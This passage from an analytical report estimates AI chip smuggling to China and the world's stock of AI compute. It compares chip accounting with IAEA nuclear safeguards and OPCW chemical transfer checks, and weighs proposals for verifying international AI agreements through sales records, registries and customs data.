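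Nvidia's argument about servicing does not refute the estimates either, because independent workshops in China can repair eight-chip servers. Some smugglers reportedly prefer these servers to whole racks because they are easier to move. But ChinaTalk considers it unclear how useful smuggled chips are for very large clusters.

Leland Miller, of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, answered the sceptics by telling Axios that people would not take such risks without "enormous desperation" for advanced chips in China's technology industry. Such demand explains why smuggling is profitable, but not how much of it there is. Grunewald and Fist argue more convincingly that evidence may be missing because US law gives chip companies little reason to investigate their customers beyond the required checks. These companies might not see much smuggling even if it were common. By October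 2026, US officials were reportedly pointing to gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

Nvidia and its critics may also be comparing smuggling with different totals. Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips in 2025 would be 6% to 9% of the 3.2 million to 4.8 million accelerators that would account for Nvidia's revenue over nearly the same year. That is a small part of Nvidia's business but would be a very large part of China's supply.

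### New evidence since April 2026

None of the three models covers 2026, but several cases that came to light after Epoch AI finished its list concern earlier years. The EarthMade indictment, for example, would add roughly 8,500 chips from 2023 and 2024 to the list. If later cases keep adding to the known chips for 2024 and 2025, either the detection rate for those years was higher than 25% or the total was higher than 660,000 H100-equivalents.

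One new allegation is much larger than the rest. The Information reported that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that the shipments were worth at least $7.5 billion and that it is unclear how far they overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If they are real, separate from the other cases and all from before 2026, the known allegations would total about 397,000 chips. That is 85% of Epoch AI's median estimate, which would then almost certainly be too low. But the figure comes from two anonymous people who know Huang, and no public documents support it, so it should be discounted much more heavily than the Super Micro case.

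Prices are the best indication of how smuggling has changed in 2026. Semafor reports that the price of some Nvidia servers in China has doubled to nearly $1 million because a crackdown on smuggling has reduced black-market supply while buyers rush to get top chips. For an eight-chip B300 server, that would be about $125,000 per chip. Prices fell in mid-2025, when alleged diversion was heavy, so a sharp rise is consistent with less smuggling. But higher demand alone could have raised prices, and high prices make smuggling more profitable for anyone who can still get chips through.

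Legal imports have done little to relieve the shortage. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026 under the new US policy. That is about a seventh as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

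## From trade flows to an account of compute stocks

The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China are one entry in the account of China's compute stock. The equation for any country's stock over a year, with arrivals split into domestic production and imports, is:

closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements

The equation holds by definition, so a wrong answer can only come from wrong numbers. Each term needs its own record:

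| Term | Record that could supply it | Unit in the record | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Last year's closing stock, or a count on site | Chips | Chips sold before the records began |
| Domestic production | Chip designers' revenue, foundry output | Dollars or wafers | Prices and the mix of models |
| Imports | Customs statistics and shipment records | Dollars, sometimes kilograms or pieces | Codes that mix AI servers with other computers |
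| Exports | The same records from the sending side | Dollars, sometimes kilograms or pieces | False descriptions, free zones, re-exports |
| Retirements | Data-centre inventory logs | Chips | Almost no public data |

None of these records measures chips in H100-equivalents, so an analyst has to assume which models were bought and the price per chip. Suppose customs data correctly show $1 billion of AI server imports. H100 servers at $34,000 per chip would add about 29,000 H100-equivalents to the stock. If the imports were instead B200 servers at $50,000 per chip, they would contain 20,000 chips but add 50,000 H100-equivalents, because each B200 has higher throughput. The second estimate is about 70% higher, even though the customs value is correct.

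In the equation for the world's stock, one country's exports are another's imports, so trade cancels out and only production and retirements remain. Smuggling does not change this stock, because it only moves chips between countries.

### Estimating the world's stock from sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, adds up deliveries of accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025) describes a different method for each company.

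For Nvidia, the researchers start with its reported revenue from data-centre computing products and subtract a few percent for software and cloud services. They split the rest between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, then divide each model's revenue by a range of plausible prices to estimate the number sold. For example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the quarter to January 2025. At about $37,000 each, the middle of the price range for the GB200, that would be roughly 300,000 chips.

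Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom at a price that neither publishes. The researchers estimate what a TPU costs to produce and add Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would cost Google $2,500. For Amazon, the researchers extrapolate from two data centre sites in Indiana and Mississippi, which held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They assume this was about half of all Trainium2s. For Huawei, they combine outside analysts' estimates.

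Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database opened in January 2026. The later smuggling study implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI describes the study's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's total.

Much of the difference is probably due to timing. Nvidia's figures in the January release ran only to October 2025, and the five companies delivered about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of the year, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

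The stock has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If total sales kept growing at that rate, the world's stock would have reached about 44 million H100-equivalents by the end of September, twice as much as nine months earlier.

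### How errors build up

Each year's account opens with the previous year's closing stock, so an error carries over until someone counts the chips or they go out of service. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, distinguishes random from systematic measurement errors in its safeguards glossary. Random errors go in both directions and average out over repeated measurements. Systematic errors stay the same each time, so repeating the measurement does not reduce them.

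Suppose the world adds 1 million H100-equivalents in each of twelve quarters, and an analyst's estimate for each quarter is typically wrong by 10%. If the errors are random and unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is

100,000 × √12 ≈ 346,000

or 2.9% of the 12 million. If the analyst uses the same wrong price every quarter, the error is 1.2 million, or 10%.

Chip accounts suffer badly from systematic errors, because assumptions about prices and models affect many quarters at once. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive gave figures that allow a rare check. By October the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two halves of each chip separately.)

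Josh You and colleagues' model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, which was 300,000 too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which was 460,000 too few. The missing Blackwells are worth about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, and subtracting the extra Hoppers leaves a net shortfall of about 850,000 H100-equivalents. This error in counting one company's products was larger than the median estimate of all smuggling to China.

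The mix of chip models can affect estimates of computing power more than the number of chips does. In January 2026 the researchers changed their assumptions about how quickly Google switches to new TPUs. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

Chips sold before the records began are a further source of error. Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. The data also leave out retirements, although Josh You and colleagues put the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years. How much either omission matters depends on how fast sales grow:

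share of all chips sold that are more than *n* years old = (1 ÷ annual growth factor)ⁿ

If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up 6% of all the computing power ever sold, and chips more than four years old make up less than 3%. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, chips more than three years old would make up 30%, and how many of them still worked would matter a great deal.

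### China's account and its domestic chips

Old chips matter more for China, because its stock has grown more slowly than the world's. Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. The opening stock was thus a fifth of the closing stock two years later. Estimates for the other terms give nearly the same total:

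| China, 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 244,000 |
| Huawei's production | 710,000 |
| Imports of Nvidia's H20 | 220,000 |
| Calculated closing stock | 1,174,000 |

The figures add up, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the Times relied partly on Epoch AI, the source of the other figures. The match also suggests that the 1.16 million excludes smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings the total to about 1.8 million.

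Huawei's production is the largest entry, at 60% of the calculated stock, but trade data capture little of it because accelerators made in China and sold to Chinese data centres never cross a border. Trade statistics can include only some of the inputs. Huawei bought processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from abroad until tighter export controls reduced both supplies. Customs offices record such parts under broad codes for integrated circuits, and a die imported one year may end up in an accelerator sold the next.

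Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Josh You and colleagues compare figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the broker Bernstein and the US Commerce Department. Huawei's older 910B is worth about 0.35 of an H100 and the newer 910C about 0.77, so the estimates for 2025 convert as follows:

| Source | 910B chips | 910C chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
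| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 of both | | 70,000 to 150,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Bernstein's figure is harder to dismiss, yet it lies outside Epoch AI's 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. The researchers trusted SemiAnalysis because its estimate is much more detailed. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the range narrower than the disagreement among analysts justifies.

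Quarterly figures for Huawei add little to the annual estimate. Voronoi reports 132,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, which is a quarter of Epoch AI's annual estimate. Epoch AI spreads annual totals evenly across quarters when it has no better data, so the quarterly series would not show a sudden rise or a halt in production. In early 2026, the sales database included no Chinese designer other than Huawei, so the true production term is larger than Huawei's output.

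Some checks on chip estimates do not depend on sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* calculates how much memory, packaging and wafer capacity a given number of chips would use, and compares the result with estimates of supply. If Huawei could not have obtained enough memory for 600,000 of its 910C chips, an estimate of 600,000 would be too high. ChinaTalk's companion to its count of Chinese chips works backwards from the computing power needed to train and run China's AI models.

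A direct count of Chinese data centres would be better still, but few are public. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one that researchers have measured. It has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

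### Location, ownership and use

Even perfect records would give different totals for China, depending on whether the account assigns chips by location, owner or user. For example, Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks, or about 5,800 H100-equivalents, to an Indonesian telecoms company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the buyer, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, paid about $100 million and had already secured a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health.

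| Hardware | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indosat's racks in Jakarta | Indonesia | Indonesia | China |
| Megaspeed servers in Malaysia rented to Alibaba | Malaysia | Singapore | China |
| H20s in a Chinese company's own data centre | China | China | China |

If INF Tech ended its contract and an Australian company took its place, China's total counted by user would fall by 5,800 H100-equivalents, even though no server had moved. The terms of the stock equation therefore have to be defined differently depending on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. By location, imports are shipments across the border, which customs offices record. By owner, imports are purchases from foreign companies, which may appear in revenue figures. By user, imports are new rental contracts, which normally only the cloud company and its customer see.

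Epoch AI has published estimates on all three bases since April 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents the estimates by owner. These divide total sales among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Its "China" category covers chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, and it counts smuggled chips in a separate category.

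Estimates by user look very different from estimates by owner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which owns very little of its hardware, used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Adding that figure to the chips owned by Microsoft, Oracle and the other companies OpenAI rents from would count the same hardware twice.

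In October 2026 Epoch AI added estimates by location, which combine customs records with domestic production and come closest to the stock equation. By these estimates, 72% of all AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The table shows how China's share of a world stock of 22 million at the end of 2025 depends on which chips count as Chinese. The last row uses ChinaTalk's total, with its lower estimate of smuggled chips.

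| Chips counted as China's | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Bought officially or made in China | 1.16 million | 5% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 8% |
| All chips that Chinese companies use, including abroad | 2.8 million | 13% |

The 10% figure from customs records falls between the last two rows. It covers a longer period, so the gap between it and the 8% figure is not evidence of hidden chips. But a writer could make China's share of the world's computing power look small or large by accurately quoting either 5% or 13%.

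### Material balance

An account of this kind becomes a test for diversion when someone compares it with a physical count. Nuclear inspectors have done this for decades. They divide the places that hold nuclear material into areas and calculate for each one:

unaccounted material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − counted closing stock

The part in brackets is what should be there according to the books. Megaspeed's missing 50,000 GPUs are a difference of this kind.

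The unaccounted amount that counts as suspicious depends on the material. For nuclear sites that hold separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA says the unaccounted amount should be zero and any other result calls for an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a clerical mistake. Plants that process powders and liquids have to weigh and sample their material, so they always have some unaccounted amount. The IAEA estimates its standard deviation, σ, from the errors in each measurement. The alarm threshold is usually two or three times σ. Measurement error alone would push the amount beyond ±3σ in only 0.27% of cases.

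The expected σ is 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kilograms, so a 3σ alarm would sound only if at least 240 kilograms appeared to be missing. The IAEA considers that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Accounts alone are therefore too coarse for a large plant, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

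AI chips should be easier to account for, because they are separate items with serial numbers. Their supply chain is also narrow, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives as one reason to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would establish where the chips are on one date and then make sure that none leave unnoticed. The IAEA also matches the shipments one site reports with the receipts another reports. Analysts attempt the same with mirror statistics, which are much coarser.

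Current public accounts make little use of these advantages. They infer the number of chips from revenue, which introduces measurement errors much like those at a plant that weighs powder. The physical count is also incomplete. In September 2026, Epoch AI's survey of data centres covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A world balance based on that survey would leave more than half the stock unaccounted for, simply because nobody has counted it.

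### What a 3% error could hide

Suppose a future survey did cover every declared data centre, and its σ was 3% of the world's stock. With a stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, one σ would be 660,000, equal to the median estimate of smuggled chips. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, 1.6 million, would exceed an alarm threshold of 2σ (1.3 million) but not one of 3σ (2 million). The median estimate is below both thresholds, so smugglers could have moved that many chips to undeclared sites without setting off the alarm.

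σ would have to fall to 1% for a loss of 660,000 to reach a 3σ threshold. Even then, the loss would be detected only about half the time, because measurement errors would push the result below the threshold as often as above it. A 95% chance of detection would require a σ of about 0.65%.

A 3% error in the world's account of AI chips would be about 650,000 H100-equivalents, and a single large training cluster can be that big. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, had about 1 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. Josh You and colleagues count 1.5 of these as one H100-equivalent, which puts the site at about 667,000. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI, which developed the Grok models, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents for all its AI work at the end of 2025. A 3% error could therefore be as large as a leading AI developer's entire stock of chips. If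 the world's stock has since doubled, 3% is now 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025.

The same number of missing chips is easier to detect when chips are tracked by country or company rather than worldwide. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock but about a third of China's. Megaspeed's missing GPUs are only about half a percent of the world's stock, but more than a third of the company's imports.

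An account has to be accurate enough to detect the smallest loss that matters. For nuclear material, the IAEA calls this a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Computing power has no such natural threshold, so any figure depends on what people fear a hidden cluster could do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very low one. It would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites and any training run above 10²⁴ operations. At half of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that limit. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would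 take 25 minutes if they could all work together at the same efficiency.

No account inferred from revenue or customs values could find 16 missing chips among 22 million. A count by serial number could, but the work increases steeply as the target gets smaller. The IAEA has a formula for the number of items that inspectors must check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items on the operator's list, D is the number of missing items that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the acceptable risk of checking only items that are present. Take an operator that lists 10,000 servers with eight H100s each, and accept a 5% risk:

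| Missing servers | H100-equivalents | Servers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,000 | 60 |
| 100 | 800 | 296 |
| 10 | 80 | 2,589 |
| 2 | 16 | 7,764 |

Inspectors could find a loss of 800 H100-equivalents by checking 3% of the servers, but they would have to check more than three quarters to find a loss of 16. These figures assume that inspectors choose the servers at random and can tell a real one from a fake. The IAEA warns of operators who replace missing items with dummies or borrow real ones from another site for an inspection. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case used dummies in this way.

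### Where chips differ from nuclear material

The main plutonium isotope in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a kilogram that went missing in 1970 is still a concern. A chip that went missing in 2022 would add little to a modern cluster and may soon stop working. Old errors in chip accounts are therefore less serious, but a count also goes out of date quickly. At the past year's growth rate, a complete inventory would cover only half of the world's stock after nine months.

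The significant quantity for hidden chips would also have to fall over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as they are now. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data keep raising the capability of models trained with a given amount of computing.

Inspectors would also have less time to respond. The IAEA times its inspections partly by how long it would take to turn stolen material into a bomb component, which is about seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. A diverted AI server is already a finished product, and its new owner only has to supply power, cooling and a network.

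The value of a chip depends on its memory and its connections to other chips, whereas inspectors can learn most of what they need to know about a piece of plutonium from its weight and isotopic composition. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so an account of the same chips would show very different growth depending on the measure used. According to Scher and Thiergart, a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join a large training run. But better methods of distributed training could let several sites with about 5,000 chips each work as one, so inspectors could not safely ignore small sites.

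Nuclear material is also easier to detect than AI chips. Detectors pick up its gamma rays and neutrons, and a cloth wiped across a surface can collect traces of uranium long after the material is gone. A running accelerator draws power and gives off heat, but so does any other server, and an accelerator switched off in a warehouse does neither.

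## Whether states could share such data under an agreement

Finding a switched-off chip depends on records of who bought it and where it went. Governments hold much better records than they publish. If governments compared these records, they could follow shipments across borders instead of inferring chip movements from monthly trade totals. States already compare such records for dangerous chemicals and nuclear equipment, with mixed results.

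### Records that governments keep to themselves

Where US export controls apply, an American exporter's pre-departure filing includes the goods' export control classification number. This is far more useful than a tariff code, because the US control list has separate entries for advanced AI chips (3A090) and the computers containing them (4A090). An official with access to the filings can therefore pick out controlled accelerators.

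Licence files add the intended user and purpose, and they include refused applications, which show who tried to buy. Customs offices in other countries hold complete import and export declarations. Taiwan's are probably the most valuable, because they cover the many shipments that US filings miss.

Secrecy laws protect these records, but governments can usually make exceptions, so sharing them is mainly a political decision in the United States, the European Union and China. US law exempts export filings from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that secrecy is against the national interest, and it protects licence records similarly. EU customs officials are bound by professional secrecy but can exchange data under an international agreement. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official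 approval.

Customs offices can already share some data under the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which the United States, China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have all accepted. An office with reasonable grounds to doubt a declaration can ask its counterpart abroad for the matching one. It may use the answer only for the purpose it gave, and the other side can refuse on several grounds. Such requests could help to check one suspicious shipment, but not to keep a running record of every chip.

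Since 1990, Canada and the United States have each used the other's import records to compile statistics on their own exports to that country. States can therefore exchange trade data routinely and on a large scale, at least when they are allies with little to hide from each other.

The commercial objections are more serious for AI chips than for most goods. A few companies make nearly all the sales, so even a short list of shipments would reveal Nvidia's customers, quantities and prices to competitors such as Huawei. A list of buildings with large AI clusters would also help anyone planning to sabotage them. Scher and colleagues accept the risk that sensitive information could leak under their proposed treaty.

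An agreement could reduce this risk by leaving out prices and having states send the records to a neutral office, which would tell governments only about entries that failed to match. Matching individual machines would also require serial numbers from the manufacturers.

### Four proposals for reporting chips

Researchers who want international limits on AI development have made most of the detailed proposals. Scher and colleagues would compare past sales with the clusters that owners declare. Scher and Thiergart describe a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds a worldwide registry of chip production and sales. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests analysing customs data, which can be done without access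 to the suspected country.

| Proposal | Contents of the reports | Who reports to whom | Response to a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records (Scher and colleagues) | Several years of chip and server sales; all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Companies and cluster owners to national authorities; foreign inspectors see samples | Inspection of sites that may hold the missing chips |
| Chain of custody (Scher and Thiergart) | Transfers and storage along the supply chain; each chip's owner and location | Companies and chip owners to a central regulator | Left open, because the proposal does not cover enforcement |
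| Supply registry (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Production volumes, specifications, sales and destinations | Chipmakers, foundries and suppliers to an international body | Warnings to governments, which may refuse licences, investigate customers or restrict trade |
| Customs analysis (Wasil and colleagues) | Import and export records that already exist | Traders to their own customs offices; the suspected state reports nothing | A finding of non-compliance if imports far exceed the needs of declared sites |

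Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. They propose that authorities monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. These deadlines roughly match how long each size of cluster would need to reach the proposed training limit: about 12 days for 1,000 H100-equivalents, 117 days for 100 and two years for 16.

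They rate sales records as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of any size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful to national authorities for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer. Foreign inspectors would see only samples of the same records, so the most likely explanation for the higher rating is that these inspectors have fewer alternatives.

A chain of custody would work best for new chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip before it enters trade. They think a registry of owners and locations could be ready in less than a year. Inspectors would still need to find millions of older chips, and would have to rely on the owners to report them.

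Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a cryptographic identity at the factory and letting customs officers seize any chip missing from a registry. An alarm might go off if a chip registered to one laboratory reported activity from another region. They suggest keeping the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose old entries are very hard to change, though this would not stop someone from making a false entry. They concede that a chain of custody without regular, credible checks could become "symbolic".

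Their supply registry also has a political weakness. They suggest that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan help decide which chips it covers. China would have no say, although Huawei provides more of China's AI computing power than any foreign company does. China would have little reason to trust rules its competitors had written.

### Checking a country through its trading partners

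The method of Wasil and colleagues can work without the suspected country's own figures, because every other country records its trade with it:

net arrivals in country B = exports to B that other countries report − imports from B that other countries report

Suppose Taiwan, the United States and Singapore report sending 90,000 accelerators to country B, and other countries report receiving 15,000 from it. B should then have gained 75,000. If it declares only 50,000, it must explain the other 25,000. B cannot remove the gap by falsifying its own customs records, because the 75,000 figure comes from other countries' records.

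But the gap does not show where the chips are. If a smuggler took them from B to country C, and C reported nothing, the chips would still seem to be in B. B's government might then be wrongly accused of hiding them. The result also depends on whether the other countries can identify accelerators in their records, which ordinary tariff codes do not allow.

Wasil and colleagues note that a country could get around the method by making chips at home or using older ones. Domestic production is the more serious problem for China, because of Huawei's output. For a country without chip factories, such as Malaysia, the method would be much more complete.

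An import surge that exceeds declared needs would be a good reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove a violation. Surges can have several lawful causes, as Malaysia's imports in early 2025 showed, and an agreement that treated them as violations would produce false accusations.

The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme is also a weaker precedent for relying on trade records than it seems. The department checks arms exports before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery, often by contacting or visiting the foreign buyer. The programme shows that governments can follow up on trade records, but not that the records are enough without such access.

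### Why document checks rate low and inspections high

Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways for the United States to check that exported chips stay where they should. A "high" rating means a method would be hard to evade even for state-backed companies. A "low" rating means an opponent with moderate resources could defeat it alone.

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
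| Inspection on site | High | Cost, staff and the need for access |
| Inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | Faked video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Staged or faked scenes |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | High | Needs a chip registry and secure storage |
| Location checks by response time | High | Cannot see chips in transit or storage |

For a document check, an auditor would pick a random sample of chips and follow their paperwork from the manufacturer to the final building. Avellar and Grunewald would limit this check to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, which leaves out the resellers who appear in most smuggling cases.

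An inspector on site can read serial numbers and test whether machines work. The test is essential, as the alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case show. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically, since serial numbers can be forged.

The other two highly rated methods would be new to export control. In a random recall, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A response-time check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a server at a known location. Signals have a maximum speed, so a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald cite a cost of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

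The researchers based these ratings on judgement, not tests, and rated each method on its own, although some methods depend on others. For example, inspectors need a list of chips from sales and shipping records to check that the right ones are present. A response-time check doesn't work while a chip is in a crate, which is when shipping records are most informative.

The low rating also applies to a company's own documents. Comparing two governments' records is harder to cheat, because a forger would have to make the declarations on both sides match. But honest declarations often don't match either, as experience with chemicals has shown.

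### Chemical transfers: 567 mismatches in 807

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires almost every country to report its trade in certain chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention divides these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with little use except as weapons. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry also uses, some in huge quantities.

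The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that each country reports how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it sent to and received from each partner over a year. The OPCW compares the two countries' figures, much as economists do with mirror statistics. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) counts a difference as a discrepancy if it exceeds the quantity at which countries must declare the chemical, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3.

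The declarations for 2023 covered 1,613 such transfers, according to the OPCW (2025). Of the 807 that were large enough to count, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, more than 25 years after the convention took effect. The discrepancies involved 89 countries.

Both countries declared 28 of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers, and only the receiving country declared the other one. Both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each transfer, so they report the same event at about the same time. For the other schedules, each country separately adds up its trade for the year.

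Most mismatches probably have innocent causes. A cargo may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two countries record it in different years. One country may count goods in transit that the other leaves out, or record the country of origin instead of the country of dispatch. The two countries may treat diluted mixtures differently, and a trading company may not know it has to report. In 2008 the member states agreed that an import means the physical movement of a chemical into a country, excluding transit. This shared definition helps only if companies and customs officers apply it.

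When two countries' figures don't match, the OPCW asks both to check them with companies and customs and to explain the difference on a standard form. They can then correct their declarations. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) includes guidance on keeping these exchanges confidential. Late filings slow the process. Only 76 of the 102 countries that filed annual declarations for 2023 did so on time.

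A high rate of innocent mismatches would make diversion much harder to find. Suppose countries compare 1,000 chip transfers a year, ten of which conceal a diversion and fail to match. If 70% of the honest transfers also failed to match, inspectors would have to investigate about 700 cases to find those ten. At the Schedule 1 rate of one in 29, they would have to investigate about 44. A sample of 29 is too small to give a reliable rate, but the difference between the two systems is large.

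Countries could report AI chips under the Schedule 1 model, with each side sending one notice per consignment. There would be far more notices than under Schedule 1. If an average consignment held 50 eight-chip servers, the 3.2 million to 4.8 million accelerators that Nvidia may have sold in fiscal 2026 would require 8,000 to 12,000 notices from each side, even if every consignment crossed only one border. Software could match that many notices if both sides used the same consignment number and counted chips in the same way. Otherwise, one country might report 50 servers and the other 400 accelerators for the same consignment.

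### Nuclear exports and the IAEA

Under the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement in force in about 140 countries, governments report exports of listed nuclear equipment every three months. Each report is due within 60 days of the end of the quarter and gives the type, quantity, date and intended location of the exports. The importing country has to confirm a delivery only if the IAEA asks.

This system produces fewer innocent mismatches because it does not compare two complete sets of annual totals. It also reveals less, because an importer knows which deliveries have attracted attention. Its greatest weakness is that it depends on the exporter. Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA, and acknowledged this only in 2003. At the time of the import, China had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Additional Protocol did not exist.

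In the early 2000s, investigators uncovered the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. The IAEA then began to study nuclear trade more actively and set up a team to analyse such purchases. Some governments encourage their companies to pass on suspicious enquiries, including orders the companies refused.

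Sharing data on refused orders would also help track chips. A smuggler turned away by one server builder can try another, and the builders may not know about each other's suspicions. In the Thailand case, for example, a supplier stopped the first attempt to buy servers, and a second attempt followed. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls, already tell each other about some refused licences. But China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members, so the arrangement misses much of the route that AI chips take.

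### Malaysia, Taiwan and Singapore

Some countries on that route have introduced parts of such a system on their own. Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 covers American AI chips in transit and transshipment as well as ordinary exports, so it applies to goods that may never appear in import statistics. It requires 30 days' notice, as the rule for Schedule 1 chemicals does. But the notices go to Malaysia's trade ministry, and the rule doesn't require the ministry to share them with Taiwan, the United States or anyone else.

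A permit rule can record only the shipments that people declare honestly. In October 2026 Malaysia stopped falsely declared servers worth $12.2 million, enough for roughly 240 to 360 accelerators. This shows that Malaysia can enforce its rules, but comparing permits would not have found the servers.

Taiwan also requires permits for strategic technology exports, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Its greatest advantage is that its server builders know their machines' serial numbers. Gigabyte traced the Shanghai servers to a Malaysian customer through the record of a single transfer, but only after the servers had turned up in the wrong place. If Taiwan and Malaysia had routinely exchanged such records, Malaysian officials could have asked the customer about the servers earlier.

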